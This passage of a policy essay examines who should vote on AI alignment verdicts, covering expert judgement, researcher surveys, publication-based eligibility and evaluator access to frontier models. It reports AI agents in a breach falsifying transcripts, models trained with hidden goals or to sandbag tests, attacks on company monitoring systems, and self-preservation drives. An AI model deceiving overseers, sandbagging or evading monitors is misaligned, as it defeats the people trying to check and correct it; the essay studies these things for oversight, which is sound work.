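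People also need to find out whether they were right. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, argue that experience produces expertise only when feedback is immediate and accurate, which is possible only if the task is predictable. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, had already argued that competence depends on the task as well as the person. In his review, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters and livestock judges performed well, while stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared in both groups because they were good at some parts of their jobs and bad at others. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and believe it is the norm.

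Their two conditions concern intuition. In a field without settled methods, people voting on an alignment verdict would need intuition to decide which evidence matters and how far to trust it, even though they would presumably study it at length. How reliable their intuition would be depends on which of the verdict's three questions they are answering.

Judging what tests show about a present model comes closest to meeting the conditions. A tester who suspects that a model behaves differently when it appears to be unsupervised can change the prompt, run it a thousand times and get an answer the same day. Researchers can also plant a flaw in a model and see whether testers find it.

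Some of this feedback is misleading, though. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his suspicions by feeling the patients' tongues, but he did not wash his hands in between, so he gave them the disease he had predicted. A developer could make a similar mistake by training a model until it passed a test for deception. Passing would strengthen the developer's confidence even if the model had only learned to pass that test.

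The feedback is much worse for the second question, what the results imply for stronger systems or different uses. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters whose experience of ordinary fires had not prepared them for one in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding. People judging a more capable model would be in a similar position, although each new release would give them some feedback. A researcher who predicted in writing how each new model would differ from the last could build a useful record within a few years, but each prediction would cover only the next model. The Statement on Superintelligence would have voters judge a system far beyond any they had tested, and they might learn of a mistake only through a catastrophe. Two of McLean's interviewees would focus on language models, however likely these were to lead to human-level AI, because researchers can study them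 now and can't study kinds of system that don't exist yet.

People sometimes work out how to do something nobody has done before. Goldman gives the example of the engineers who first tried to land a spacecraft on the moon. They had to find a series of steps that worked among indefinitely many possible ones. But they could rely on a well-tested theory of how rockets and gravity behave, and they could learn from failed attempts. Alignment researchers have no comparable theory of why a well-behaved model would stay well behaved as it became more capable.

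Feedback can't show who is right on the third question, whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If a model with a one-in-100 chance of causing a catastrophe runs for ten years without causing one, that does not show that taking the chance was reasonable. An experienced risk analyst could usefully point out that a government accepts one danger while banning a smaller one, but this would not make her own tolerance for risk the correct one.

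A panel cannot avoid these problems by giving more weight to its most confident members. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he knew how each would perform. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but his sense of understanding each candidate stayed as strong as before.

### Is alignment a cognitive island?

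Nguyen uses the term **cognitive islands** for fields in which outsiders cannot check the experts at all. Such a field must be both subtle and isolated. A field is subtle if there is no test of expertise whose results a non-expert can understand. Aeronautical engineering is not subtle, since anyone can see that planes rarely crash. A field is isolated if it has no links to another field that has such a test. Particle physics is probably subtle, but it isn't isolated, because nuclear engineers depend on it and anyone can see that their reactors work.

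If a field meets both conditions, it takes expertise to recognise expertise. Nguyen thinks morality and art are the likeliest examples. Nguyen also concludes that people who disagree about the subject will disagree about who the experts are, so there can be no "public license", a way of certifying experts that all sides accept. People with bad judgement will also tend to choose advisers who share their faults, and will become more certain when those advisers agree with them. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and it can form even if everyone involved is honest and careful.

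Anyone can see that something has gone wrong when a model breaks into another company's systems. It is much harder to recognise that a model is aligned, because a misaligned model might behave well for as long as good behaviour served its goals.

The field has some links to computer security and machine learning, where outsiders can see some of the results. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, came partly out of safety research, and users can see that chatbots trained this way tend to follow instructions. But this supports only some of what alignment researchers claim, whereas a working reactor is evidence for the physics its engineers relied on. A working chatbot is evidence that its developers can make a present model useful, but it provides little evidence about a system more capable than the people testing it.

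Nguyen calls a near-island a "cognitive swamp". His example is high-end finance before the mortgage crash, which was so hard for outsiders to check that for a time it worked much like an island. Predictions about more capable AI also seem to be a swamp. Judgements about present models are easier to assess, because outsiders can check at least some of the results. The question of how much risk is acceptable may well be an island, since it is largely a moral one.

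The lack of a public licence is the most serious of these problems for a vote, because an eligibility rule is an attempt to create such a licence. If Tegmark and Ball each nominated ten people to judge the safety of a superintelligence, their lists would probably overlap little. Each could sincerely say he had picked the people with the best judgement.

### If nobody qualifies

A sceptic could use all this to argue against voting. Experts' votes deserve authority only if the experts are more likely to be right than the people they would overrule. Nobody has a track record, good feedback or a proven theory for systems far more capable than any yet tested. So nobody has shown that they meet this condition, and no vote on whether such systems are aligned should carry authority. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, asks more broadly why anyone should assume that an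 expert's belief in a claim is evidence for it.

One reply is that expertise comes in degrees. Nguyen uses it against another philosopher, Michael Cholbi, who had argued that moral experts are of no use to anyone because people who can recognise them don't need their advice. Nguyen answers that most people have some ability to recognise experts and still have something to learn from them. A student whose adviser keeps raising arguments that she could not have produced herself, but accepts on reflection, can reasonably conclude that he knows more than she does. A machine-learning researcher could identify a good alignment researcher in much the same way. Nguyen admits that this would not help someone whose own judgement was badly wrong to begin with.

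A stronger reply to the sceptic is that expertise also varies by question. Someone who has tested models for years may deserve a vote on how to interpret the evidence from a present model, but no special say in whether the public should accept the remaining risk. Some people surely make better predictions about more capable systems than others do, but even the best may fall below Goldman's minimum for expertise. The sceptic therefore has a strong case against a vote that certifies a future superintelligence as safe, but a much weaker one against a vote on whether a present model has failed.

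Another reply is that somebody will decide anyway. If alignment researchers declined to vote because they were unqualified, American developers would still decide when to release their models, and the developers have no proven theory of alignment either. Some philosophers would also dispute the claim that there are no experts. *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* discusses definitions of an expert that depend on the social function the person serves. Under such a definition, the best available advisers might count as experts even if they knew rather little.

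This reply shows that a decision has to be made, but not that experts should have the final word. Even the answer "nobody can tell" favours one outcome, since it lets a model stay on the market under the EU's rules and leaves the ban in place under the Statement on Superintelligence. Someone who doubts that anyone is an expert on alignment would therefore still have to choose between these defaults, and could not leave that choice to the experts.

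## Does a publication record pick out the right voters?

Published papers are among the easiest signs of expertise to check. Anyone can look up who wrote a paper and where it appeared, so a rule based on papers leaves less to the discretion of whoever picks the voters. The EU's panel required "proven scientific impact" without saying how much was enough. Researchers who survey AI experts have had to be more precise, because they need a list of names before they can send out questions.

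### How surveys decide who is an expert

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire in 2012 and 2013 to four groups of people they considered experts. AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, uses a fixed rule instead. It writes to everyone it can reach who published in a given year at one of six leading outlets: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Before 2023 it used only NeurIPS and ICML. In AI Impacts' *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology*, Grace prefers this rule to "less transparent judgments of expertise". One paper on any topic is enough, so an author who works on compressing images counts as much as one who studies deception in language models.

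The latest edition, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published in 2023 and got 2,052 responses, a rate of 10%. It analysed 1,580 responses after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

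Respondents estimated the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

These figures concern all future AI and not a particular system, so they are not an alignment verdict. But they show that a vote can depend on how much risk the voters accept, and a rule about publications can't settle how much is right. If the same people voted on whether development should go ahead, and all rejected any risk of 10% or more, 49% would vote yes. With a threshold of 25%, 74% would.

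The wording of a question can matter as much. Respondents collectively gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was whether every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098. The two events sound almost the same, and AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap. Grace sees little reason to think such forecasts are highly reliable, but she argues that they are better than the unstated guesses policy would otherwise rest on.

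Grace also checked whether the people who replied in 2023 differed from those who did not. Women were about two-thirds as likely to reply as the average person invited, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People whose first degree was from Asia were 84% as likely to reply and saw more risk. Respondents in industry and in academia both gave a median risk of at least 5%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), the peer-reviewed account of that edition, reports that most groups responded at similar rates.

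The list has a bigger gap at the frontier developers. AI Impacts thinks it probably under-represents their researchers, because these companies publish less and less at the six outlets. The list would also make an awkward electorate, since about 90% of the people on it did not reply. At that response rate, they could not reach a verdict that required a majority of everyone eligible, as an alert from the EU panel does.

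### What machine-learning authors know about alignment

A paper at one of these outlets shows its author knows something about machine learning. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested whether such people also know the ideas alignment researchers use. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, who had at least a year of postgraduate experience in machine learning or at least one peer-reviewed paper. He added about 100 doctoral students, about 20 contacts from LinkedIn, and AI safety researchers from a fellowship in Cambridge that he had also attended. About 10% responded, giving him 111 respondents. Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

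Field asked respondents how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning, on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". Instrumental convergence is the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals. For example, a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than their supervisors. Coherent extrapolated volition is an older proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed.

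| Had at most heard of the idea | Academics | All respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 80% | 77% |
| Instrumental convergence | 70% | 63% |
| Scalable oversight | 63% | 58% |
| Empirical risk minimisation (machine learning) | 26% | 43% |
| Markov random fields (machine learning) | 44% | 41% |
| The alignment problem | 30% | 33% |

Field's results show that 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, another 16% knew a little about it, and some of the remaining 63% had at least heard the name. His abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of the idea, and other sites have repeated this. Awareness among machine-learning researchers could still be lower than in his table, because people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

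People can know an idea without knowing the term for it, however. About half of the respondents (51%) agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to the instrumental convergence thesis. Some of them must have reached that view without knowing the term. Since more than 40% did not know two standard concepts from machine learning, a vocabulary test would exclude many competent people in either field.

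### Does ignorance cause doubt, or does worry cause reading?

The people who knew these ideas best tended to be more worried. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of everyone else. Of those who knew instrumental convergence, 29% thought future AI would be a tool without goals of its own, compared with 41% of the rest. Most of these associations were weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. The groups were also small. About 25 people knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, so the 15% is three or four people.

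Even so, the choice of voters could matter a great deal. Among all of Field's respondents, 35% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI. Limiting the vote to respondents with good knowledge of scalable oversight would lower that share to 15%.

Field leans towards the view that researchers are sceptical because they don't know the literature. A researcher who has never met the argument for instrumental convergence may think an off switch obviously solves the whole problem. If Field is right, voters who don't know the literature are missing evidence, and it would be reasonable to require them to know some of it.

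But the causation could also run the other way. People who already worry about catastrophe have a reason to read about scalable oversight, while people who find the idea far-fetched have less reason to. Field's recruitment makes this harder to rule out. Most of his safety researchers came from a single fellowship, which presumably attracts people who are already concerned. There were also very few of them, apparently seven, judging by the average ratings he prints. On a five-point scale, they rated the claim that people overstate catastrophic risks at 1.57 on average, while academics rated it at 3.27 and people in industry at 3.57. A few committed people could therefore have produced much of the link between knowledge and concern.

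Field also ran an experiment in which each respondent read one of four short passages, assigned at random. Three were warnings about AI or other technology, by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention existential risk. If scepticism came mainly from never having heard the arguments, the warnings should have reduced it. Concern rose slightly, but not enough to rule out chance. This is only weak evidence against Field's reading, since nobody learns a subject from one passage that takes less than five minutes to read.

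AI Impacts also has some evidence against the idea that ignorance reliably produces scepticism. In 2023 it asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than people. Those who had thought about it little or very little gave the same median chance of extinction or a similar outcome as everyone else, 5%. But the two surveys measured different things, since people can think a lot about smarter machines without reading any alignment research. Identical medians can also hide differences among the more extreme answers.

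Both explanations are probably partly true. To separate them, someone would have to question young researchers before they chose a speciality and again several years later. Until then, a rule that treats sceptics as uninformed would rest on an unproven assumption.

### Who chooses to write about alignment?

One response to Field's findings is to count only papers on alignment. This would exclude the expert on image compression, but it would also give the vote to people who chose the subject, often because they thought the danger was serious. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more. He says he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Someone with his skills who thought the risk was negligible would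 be less likely to have taken the job or written the papers.

If 80% of alignment authors voted that a model was dangerous, the result would reflect both what they had learned from their research and what they believed before they started, and an outsider could not tell how much each contributed. Restricting the vote to authors with more alignment papers would not help, because the most worried people may also stay in the field longest.

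Surveys of machine learning researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Alignment authors could also be too hopeful about their own methods. Someone who has spent five years developing a technique for scalable oversight will want it to work, and would also be among the best-published candidates to judge a system that relies on it. These biases could partly cancel out, but nobody has measured them well enough to know.

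### Why counting papers worked better for climate science

Climate researchers have also used publications to decide whose agreement counts. In *Expert Credibility in Climate Change*, William Anderegg and colleagues (2010) listed 1,372 researchers who had helped write a major climate report or signed public statements on climate change. They classed each as convinced or unconvinced that humans had caused most of the recent warming, and counted each researcher's climate publications.

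Dissent was much rarer among people on the list who had published more. About a third of the full list were unconvinced, compared with about a tenth of the 908 people with at least 20 climate publications and 2.5% of the 200 most published. The full list was not a random sample, so the one-third figure does not estimate dissent among scientists in general. John Cook and colleagues (2016), in *Consensus on Consensus*, brought together six independent studies and found that 90–100% of publishing climate scientists agreed that humans were causing global warming, and that agreement rose with expertise.

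Critics of Anderegg's method point out that editors and reviewers may favour papers that support the majority view. If so, dissenters will have shorter publication lists whether or not they are right. Signing a public statement is also a crude measure of what someone believes. The economist Richard Tol objected instead that estimates of the consensus vary much more than people would expect from the famous figure of 97%. Cook and colleagues replied that Tol's low estimates came from people who were not experts on climate, such as economic geologists, or from self-selected groups of dissenters. They disagreed about who should count as an expert, and the size of the consensus depended on that choice.

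The case for human-caused warming could survive that argument because it never depended on a count of experts. Physicists had worked out how carbon dioxide traps heat long before anyone ranked climatologists, and satellites, ocean buoys and ice cores provide separate checks. The count was a way to inform the public of a conclusion that had other support. An alignment verdict on a system more capable than any yet tested would have much less other evidence behind it, so it would depend mostly on the count of experts and would inherit the count's biases.

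Anderegg's threshold would also be hard to copy in practice. The researchers he studied worked in a field with decades of journals. Few people who work on alignment could have 20 peer-reviewed papers on it, and those who do will mostly be senior academics. Much of the important work appears as company reports, preprints (papers posted online before peer review) and forum posts. For instance, OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR published the main accounts of the Hugging Face breach themselves.

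An eligibility rule could count this material as well. Cybernews, a technology news site, counted preprints when it polled 103 researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. But almost anyone can post a preprint, and more people would do so if it earned them a vote. The International AI Safety Report is stricter about the evidence it cites. It doesn't require peer review, but it judges each source by its originality, its impact and how openly it describes its methods and limitations. The same test could work for voters, but someone would have to read and judge each candidate's work, and the rule would lose the simplicity that made publications attractive.

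### Whose consensus would NeurIPS report?

In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford proposes that a community formed around publishing should lead the search for consensus. He argues that a legitimate process must reflect expertise, so the participants should be scientists, and must also be inclusive, so scientists should be able to join easily. But easy entry makes participation weaker evidence of expertise. More than 16,000 people attended NeurIPS in person in 2024, and Bommasani mentions that some attendees are recruiters and journalists.

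He suggests three pilot schemes, each of which would count a different set of people. A standing working group would consist of leading figures in the community and AI policy researchers. A special track for policy papers would count authors whose work the reviewers accepted. The third scheme combines debates at the conference, which could include anyone who turned up, with surveys before and after it, which would count whoever in the community replied. These groups might well disagree, and he doesn't say which of them would speak for the field. The surveys would at least show whether opinion had shifted by the end of the conference.

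The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which Bommasani takes as his model, divides its experts by speciality instead of treating the whole field as one electorate. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau chooses among them for their knowledge of the topic and for a balance of countries, genders, institutions and disciplines. It then assigns each of them to one of three working groups. The experts reach agreement through discussion instead of voting, and where they can't agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms that correspond to ranges of probability. A similar NeurIPS process could use publications to help assign people to questions as well as to admit them. People who had published on tests for deception could judge what those tests show, while the expert on image compression would have no say.

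Bommasani also acknowledges the criticism that the climate panel's reports, to reach consensus, tend to concentrate on expected outcomes, where experts can agree on numbers, and may play down more extreme possibilities. This criticism is more serious for alignment because, as he notes, AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. If NeurIPS asked whether a model might one day escape human control, the answer that experts could most easily agree on could contain very little about that possibility.

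Bommasani's own examples are narrower. He would like NeurIPS to seek agreement on which tests of AI models policymakers should trust, and on what measure should decide whether a law applies to a company, such as the amount of computing power used in training. NeurIPS authors are well placed to judge which tests to trust, and their answer would help with the part of an alignment verdict that concerns what the tests show. They are no better placed than others to decide how much risk the public should accept, and Bommasani does not claim that they are.

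### What a paper shows about its author

A peer-reviewed paper shows that its authors contributed something to their field and that a few reviewers thought it worth publishing. If it has a dozen authors, it is weaker evidence about any one of them. Whether a paper is accepted also depends partly on who reviews it. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent some submissions to two separate committees, and each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. If one accepted paper were enough to earn a vote, luck would decide many borderline cases. Requiring more papers would reduce the role of luck, but it would favour people who have had longer to publish and who work at institutions that allow them to.

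Company secrecy makes the problem worse. Someone who has spent three years testing unreleased models for a developer may know more about them than any professor but have no public record of the work. A publication record can also qualify people who have stopped following the subject. AI Impacts' latest list covered people who published in 2023, so it included those who left AI research in January 2024 and left out anyone whose first paper came out that spring. Because models change every few months, a long record may mostly reflect knowledge of systems that nobody uses any more.

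A publication record is also weak evidence of judgement. Reviewers check whether a result is new and supported by the evidence, not whether its author would recognise that the evidence about some other model was too thin to approve it. A researcher who is very good at finding flaws may see too many of them, and one who is very good at fixing them may trust the repairs too much.

A low threshold is therefore easier to defend than a high one. One substantial piece of work on the question that other experts could read and criticise would show that a candidate had engaged with the subject. An unpublished company report could qualify if the reviewers were allowed to see it, much as the EU accepts experience equivalent to a PhD. Requiring 20 papers instead of one would mainly select for seniority and probably exclude many of the people who have worked most closely with current models.

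## Must a voter have hands-on access to frontier models?

A publication rule is most likely to miss professional testers of unreleased models. They would be the first to qualify if the vote were limited to people with hands-on access. Such access ranges from prompting a model to inspecting its internals, training data and use inside the company. The argument for requiring it is that someone who has only read a developer's safety report can judge its reasoning, but can't tell whether the developer ran the right tests or left something out.

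### What each kind of access can test

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts access into four kinds. With black-box access, a tester can send a model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and lets the tester train it further. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built the model and uses it, such as training data, source code and the results of internal tests.

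Casper and colleagues argued that outside auditors need more than black-box access, which was nearly all they had to the leading private models at the time. A model accepts so many possible inputs that black-box testers can try only the few they think of, and they can't tell whether a harmless answer came from the model or from a filter around it. A tester who has the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model towards misbehaviour, or retrain it briefly to see whether it has a dangerous ability that it doesn't normally show.

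Investigators in 2026 have also relied on records of what models did inside the company and on raw reasoning traces, the working text a model generates before it acts.

| Access | Claims about alignment that it can help to test |
|---|---|
| Public chat or programming interface | The released product behaves well in situations that testers think of |
| Unreleased models, or versions without safeguards | The model behaves well without its filters |
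| Raw reasoning traces | A bad action was a mistake and not a deliberate choice |
| Weights and internal activity | The model has no hidden goal or ability that its answers conceal |
| Training data, code and earlier versions | Training did not reward the behaviour that people fear |
| Records of internal use, private talks with staff | The model has behaved well in real work, and the company follows its own safety rules |

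One kind of access doesn't replace another, so a tester with all the weights but no training records can't check what the developer rewarded. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes four claims about OpenAI's models that Apollo Research agreed in November 2026 to examine. They are that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Someone with a ChatGPT subscription could begin to test the second claim but could do almost nothing to check the others.

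*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box testing as the minimum for any useful audit, partly because its results reflect how the system behaves in practice. A tester who sees a model deceive a user doesn't need access to its weights to know that it did so. A voter may therefore need much less access to justify a vote of "not safe" than a vote of "safe". An eligibility rule that required deep access of everyone would exclude people who had found real failures without it.

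Even full access leaves much of the question unanswered. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very hard to learn much from test results about settings outside the tests. Access to a current model also doesn't let a voter inspect its successor or determine how much risk the public should accept.

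### Finding a hidden goal

In the best-known experiment on access and alignment, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere gave a model a secret goal and asked other researchers to find it (Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025).

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second AI system that scores answers roughly as a human rater would. The researchers first trained their model on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors and to conceal why it did so. The model also began to exploit errors it had only read about, which suggested that it had learned a general goal of pleasing reward models, regardless of what its users wanted.

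Four teams had up to three days to investigate the model, without knowing its hidden goal or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams could inspect the weights and search the training data, and all three discovered the goal. Their methods also included provoking odd behaviour and using sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the goal.

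This result is suggestive, but it comes from only four teams. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, there was still a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The winning teams also had both the weights and the data, so we can't tell which mattered more. In a follow-up study, researchers who already knew the secret tried eight techniques, one of which didn't require looking at the model's internals. They had the model write the user's side of a conversation, and it revealed things that it withheld when writing as the assistant.

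Later auditing games have been less favourable to deep access. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained five models, some of which sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did badly on tests to hide an ability. A second team couldn't reliably identify those models, even though it could look inside all five and retrain them. Retraining on a correct example brought out the hidden abilities, but it also improved some models that weren't sandbagging, which produced false alarms. *AuditBench* (2026) is a larger test set of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that it doesn't disclose when asked. An AI agent audited them and did best with tools that only query the model.

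Hands-on access to a model helps only people who know how to use it. An eligibility rule could test for that skill directly by asking candidates to find flaws that researchers have planted in a model. Researchers can do this with openly available models, so candidates wouldn't need a developer's permission to qualify. The tests could also serve as seed questions (questions with known answers, used to test experts).

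But a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by itself. The model that liked chocolate had learned its goal from documents that were still in the training data when the teams searched it. If a goal emerged because training happened to reward cheating, there would be no such documents to find. *AuditBench* found that models trained on invented documents were easier to audit than models trained on examples of the planted behaviour. A good score in these games would show that a candidate can find the kinds of flaws people have thought to plant.

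### Who has deep access in late 2026

Developers' own staff have the most access, though how much depends on their jobs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists the American and British government institutes for AI testing, along with METR and Apollo Research, as examples of outside groups that have had deeper access than usual. It adds that access remains at the developer's discretion. Most outside evaluators get limited access, technical information and time, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). The EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how companies can comply with the AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't explain what that means.

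People with deep access have not always used it to study alignment. When the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet around its release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), they examined its abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, as well as the strength of its safeguards. These four subjects did not include whether the model might pursue goals of its own. A rule that required only access would admit a specialist in biological weapons who had never considered that question.

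METR has worked more directly on alignment. It lists pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and two three-week exercises in which testers attacked the systems that each company uses to monitor its AI agents. Testers found new vulnerabilities in both exercises. In 2025, METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk. For that review, it received the unredacted report and a draft critique by Anthropic's staff, and interviewed key employees.

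Everyone else has to work with what developers release, which often leaves out the most capable or most worrying models. One of the models behind the Hugging Face breach was an internal OpenAI model that the company calls "highly persistent". Independent researchers could not have tested it through OpenAI's public products.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of that breach shows how much a visit can reveal and miss. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the visits in unusual detail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. OpenAI first invited them for two days at the end of July. They returned twice in August, for a total of six days.

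On the second visit, they were able to ask how OpenAI had put together the data it gave them. On the third, they received a more complete set of transcripts, after pointing out gaps. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent each other. They had also corrected some mistakes, such as taking a word that kept appearing in the messages for a stage of a project, when it was an agent's name. They learned this only on the third visit.

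OpenAI chose which dates and questions the investigation would cover, and left out earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of its own systems, and its plans to fix the problem. According to The Decoder, METR had said just before the first visit that a full investigation should examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, and that it could take weeks or months. This investigation was too short, at six days, and too restricted in its questions to settle whether they had.

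The three people on the team also had far too much evidence to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the breach. They noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but weren't confident that they would have caught one, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk said the AI analysis was "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning. The rogue agents had also falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated, though only on a small scale. A voter with the same access could have read a false record without knowing it.

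The report was still far more informative than anything outsiders could have produced alone. The UN panel used it for its brief on loss of control, so 40 people based their judgement partly on what three people had seen. This suggests that voters don't all need to visit the developer, as long as someone they trust can visit and report freely.

### What became of the September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to embed independent evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly promised to do the same, with employee-level access. Six days later more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for evaluators to have the same access as a company's highly privileged staff, control over what they publish, and protection from retaliation.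 They also wanted each developer to embed several organisations and let them say where their conclusions differed.

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI so far. In October it gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR employees can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish.

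OpenAI named its first four groups on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will send six people for four months. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internals of models, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the evaluators can see some of what OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems.

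Employees can see much more than this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to staff, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

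Evaluators also depend on staff feeling free to talk. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, an evaluator with a desk, a laptop and a staff pass could still hear little from the people who know most.

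### If the developer decides who gets in

All of this access depends on the developer's consent. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. In many cases OpenAI can also approve the individual members of a review team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If access were a condition of voting, a developer would be choosing some of the people who vote on its own model.

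Even modest selection in who gets access could change a verdict. In the invented electorate of 100 people, requiring access left 48 voters, of whom 30 (62.5%) would vote "safe", short of the two-thirds needed to pass. Suppose the developer then gives access to 12 academics who all already think the model is safe. The "safe" share rises to 42 out of 60, or 70%, and the model passes. If the developer had picked 12 academics at random, the expected share would have stayed at about 62%.

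The companies have not obviously chosen friendly outsiders. METR and Apollo are known for looking for problems, and Zvi thought all four of OpenAI's choices were good, though he suspected that Goodfire's role was close to contract work. But a developer can still influence the outsiders it chooses. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR's work relies on strong relationships with companies. They say their judgement calls in drafting and redacting were affected by knowing that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident, though they stand by their conclusions. A voter who needs the developer's permission to vote again next year would be under the same pressure.

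Another worry is that confidentiality terms may limit what evaluators can publish. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning in the Hugging Face report, although the private version had more than 100. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has refused.

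These terms would not stop a tester from voting "not safe", but they could stop her from telling the other voters why, which may be nearly as bad. If one tester among 60 voters has seen a transcript that would alarm the rest but can't describe it, her evidence will affect the result only through her own vote.

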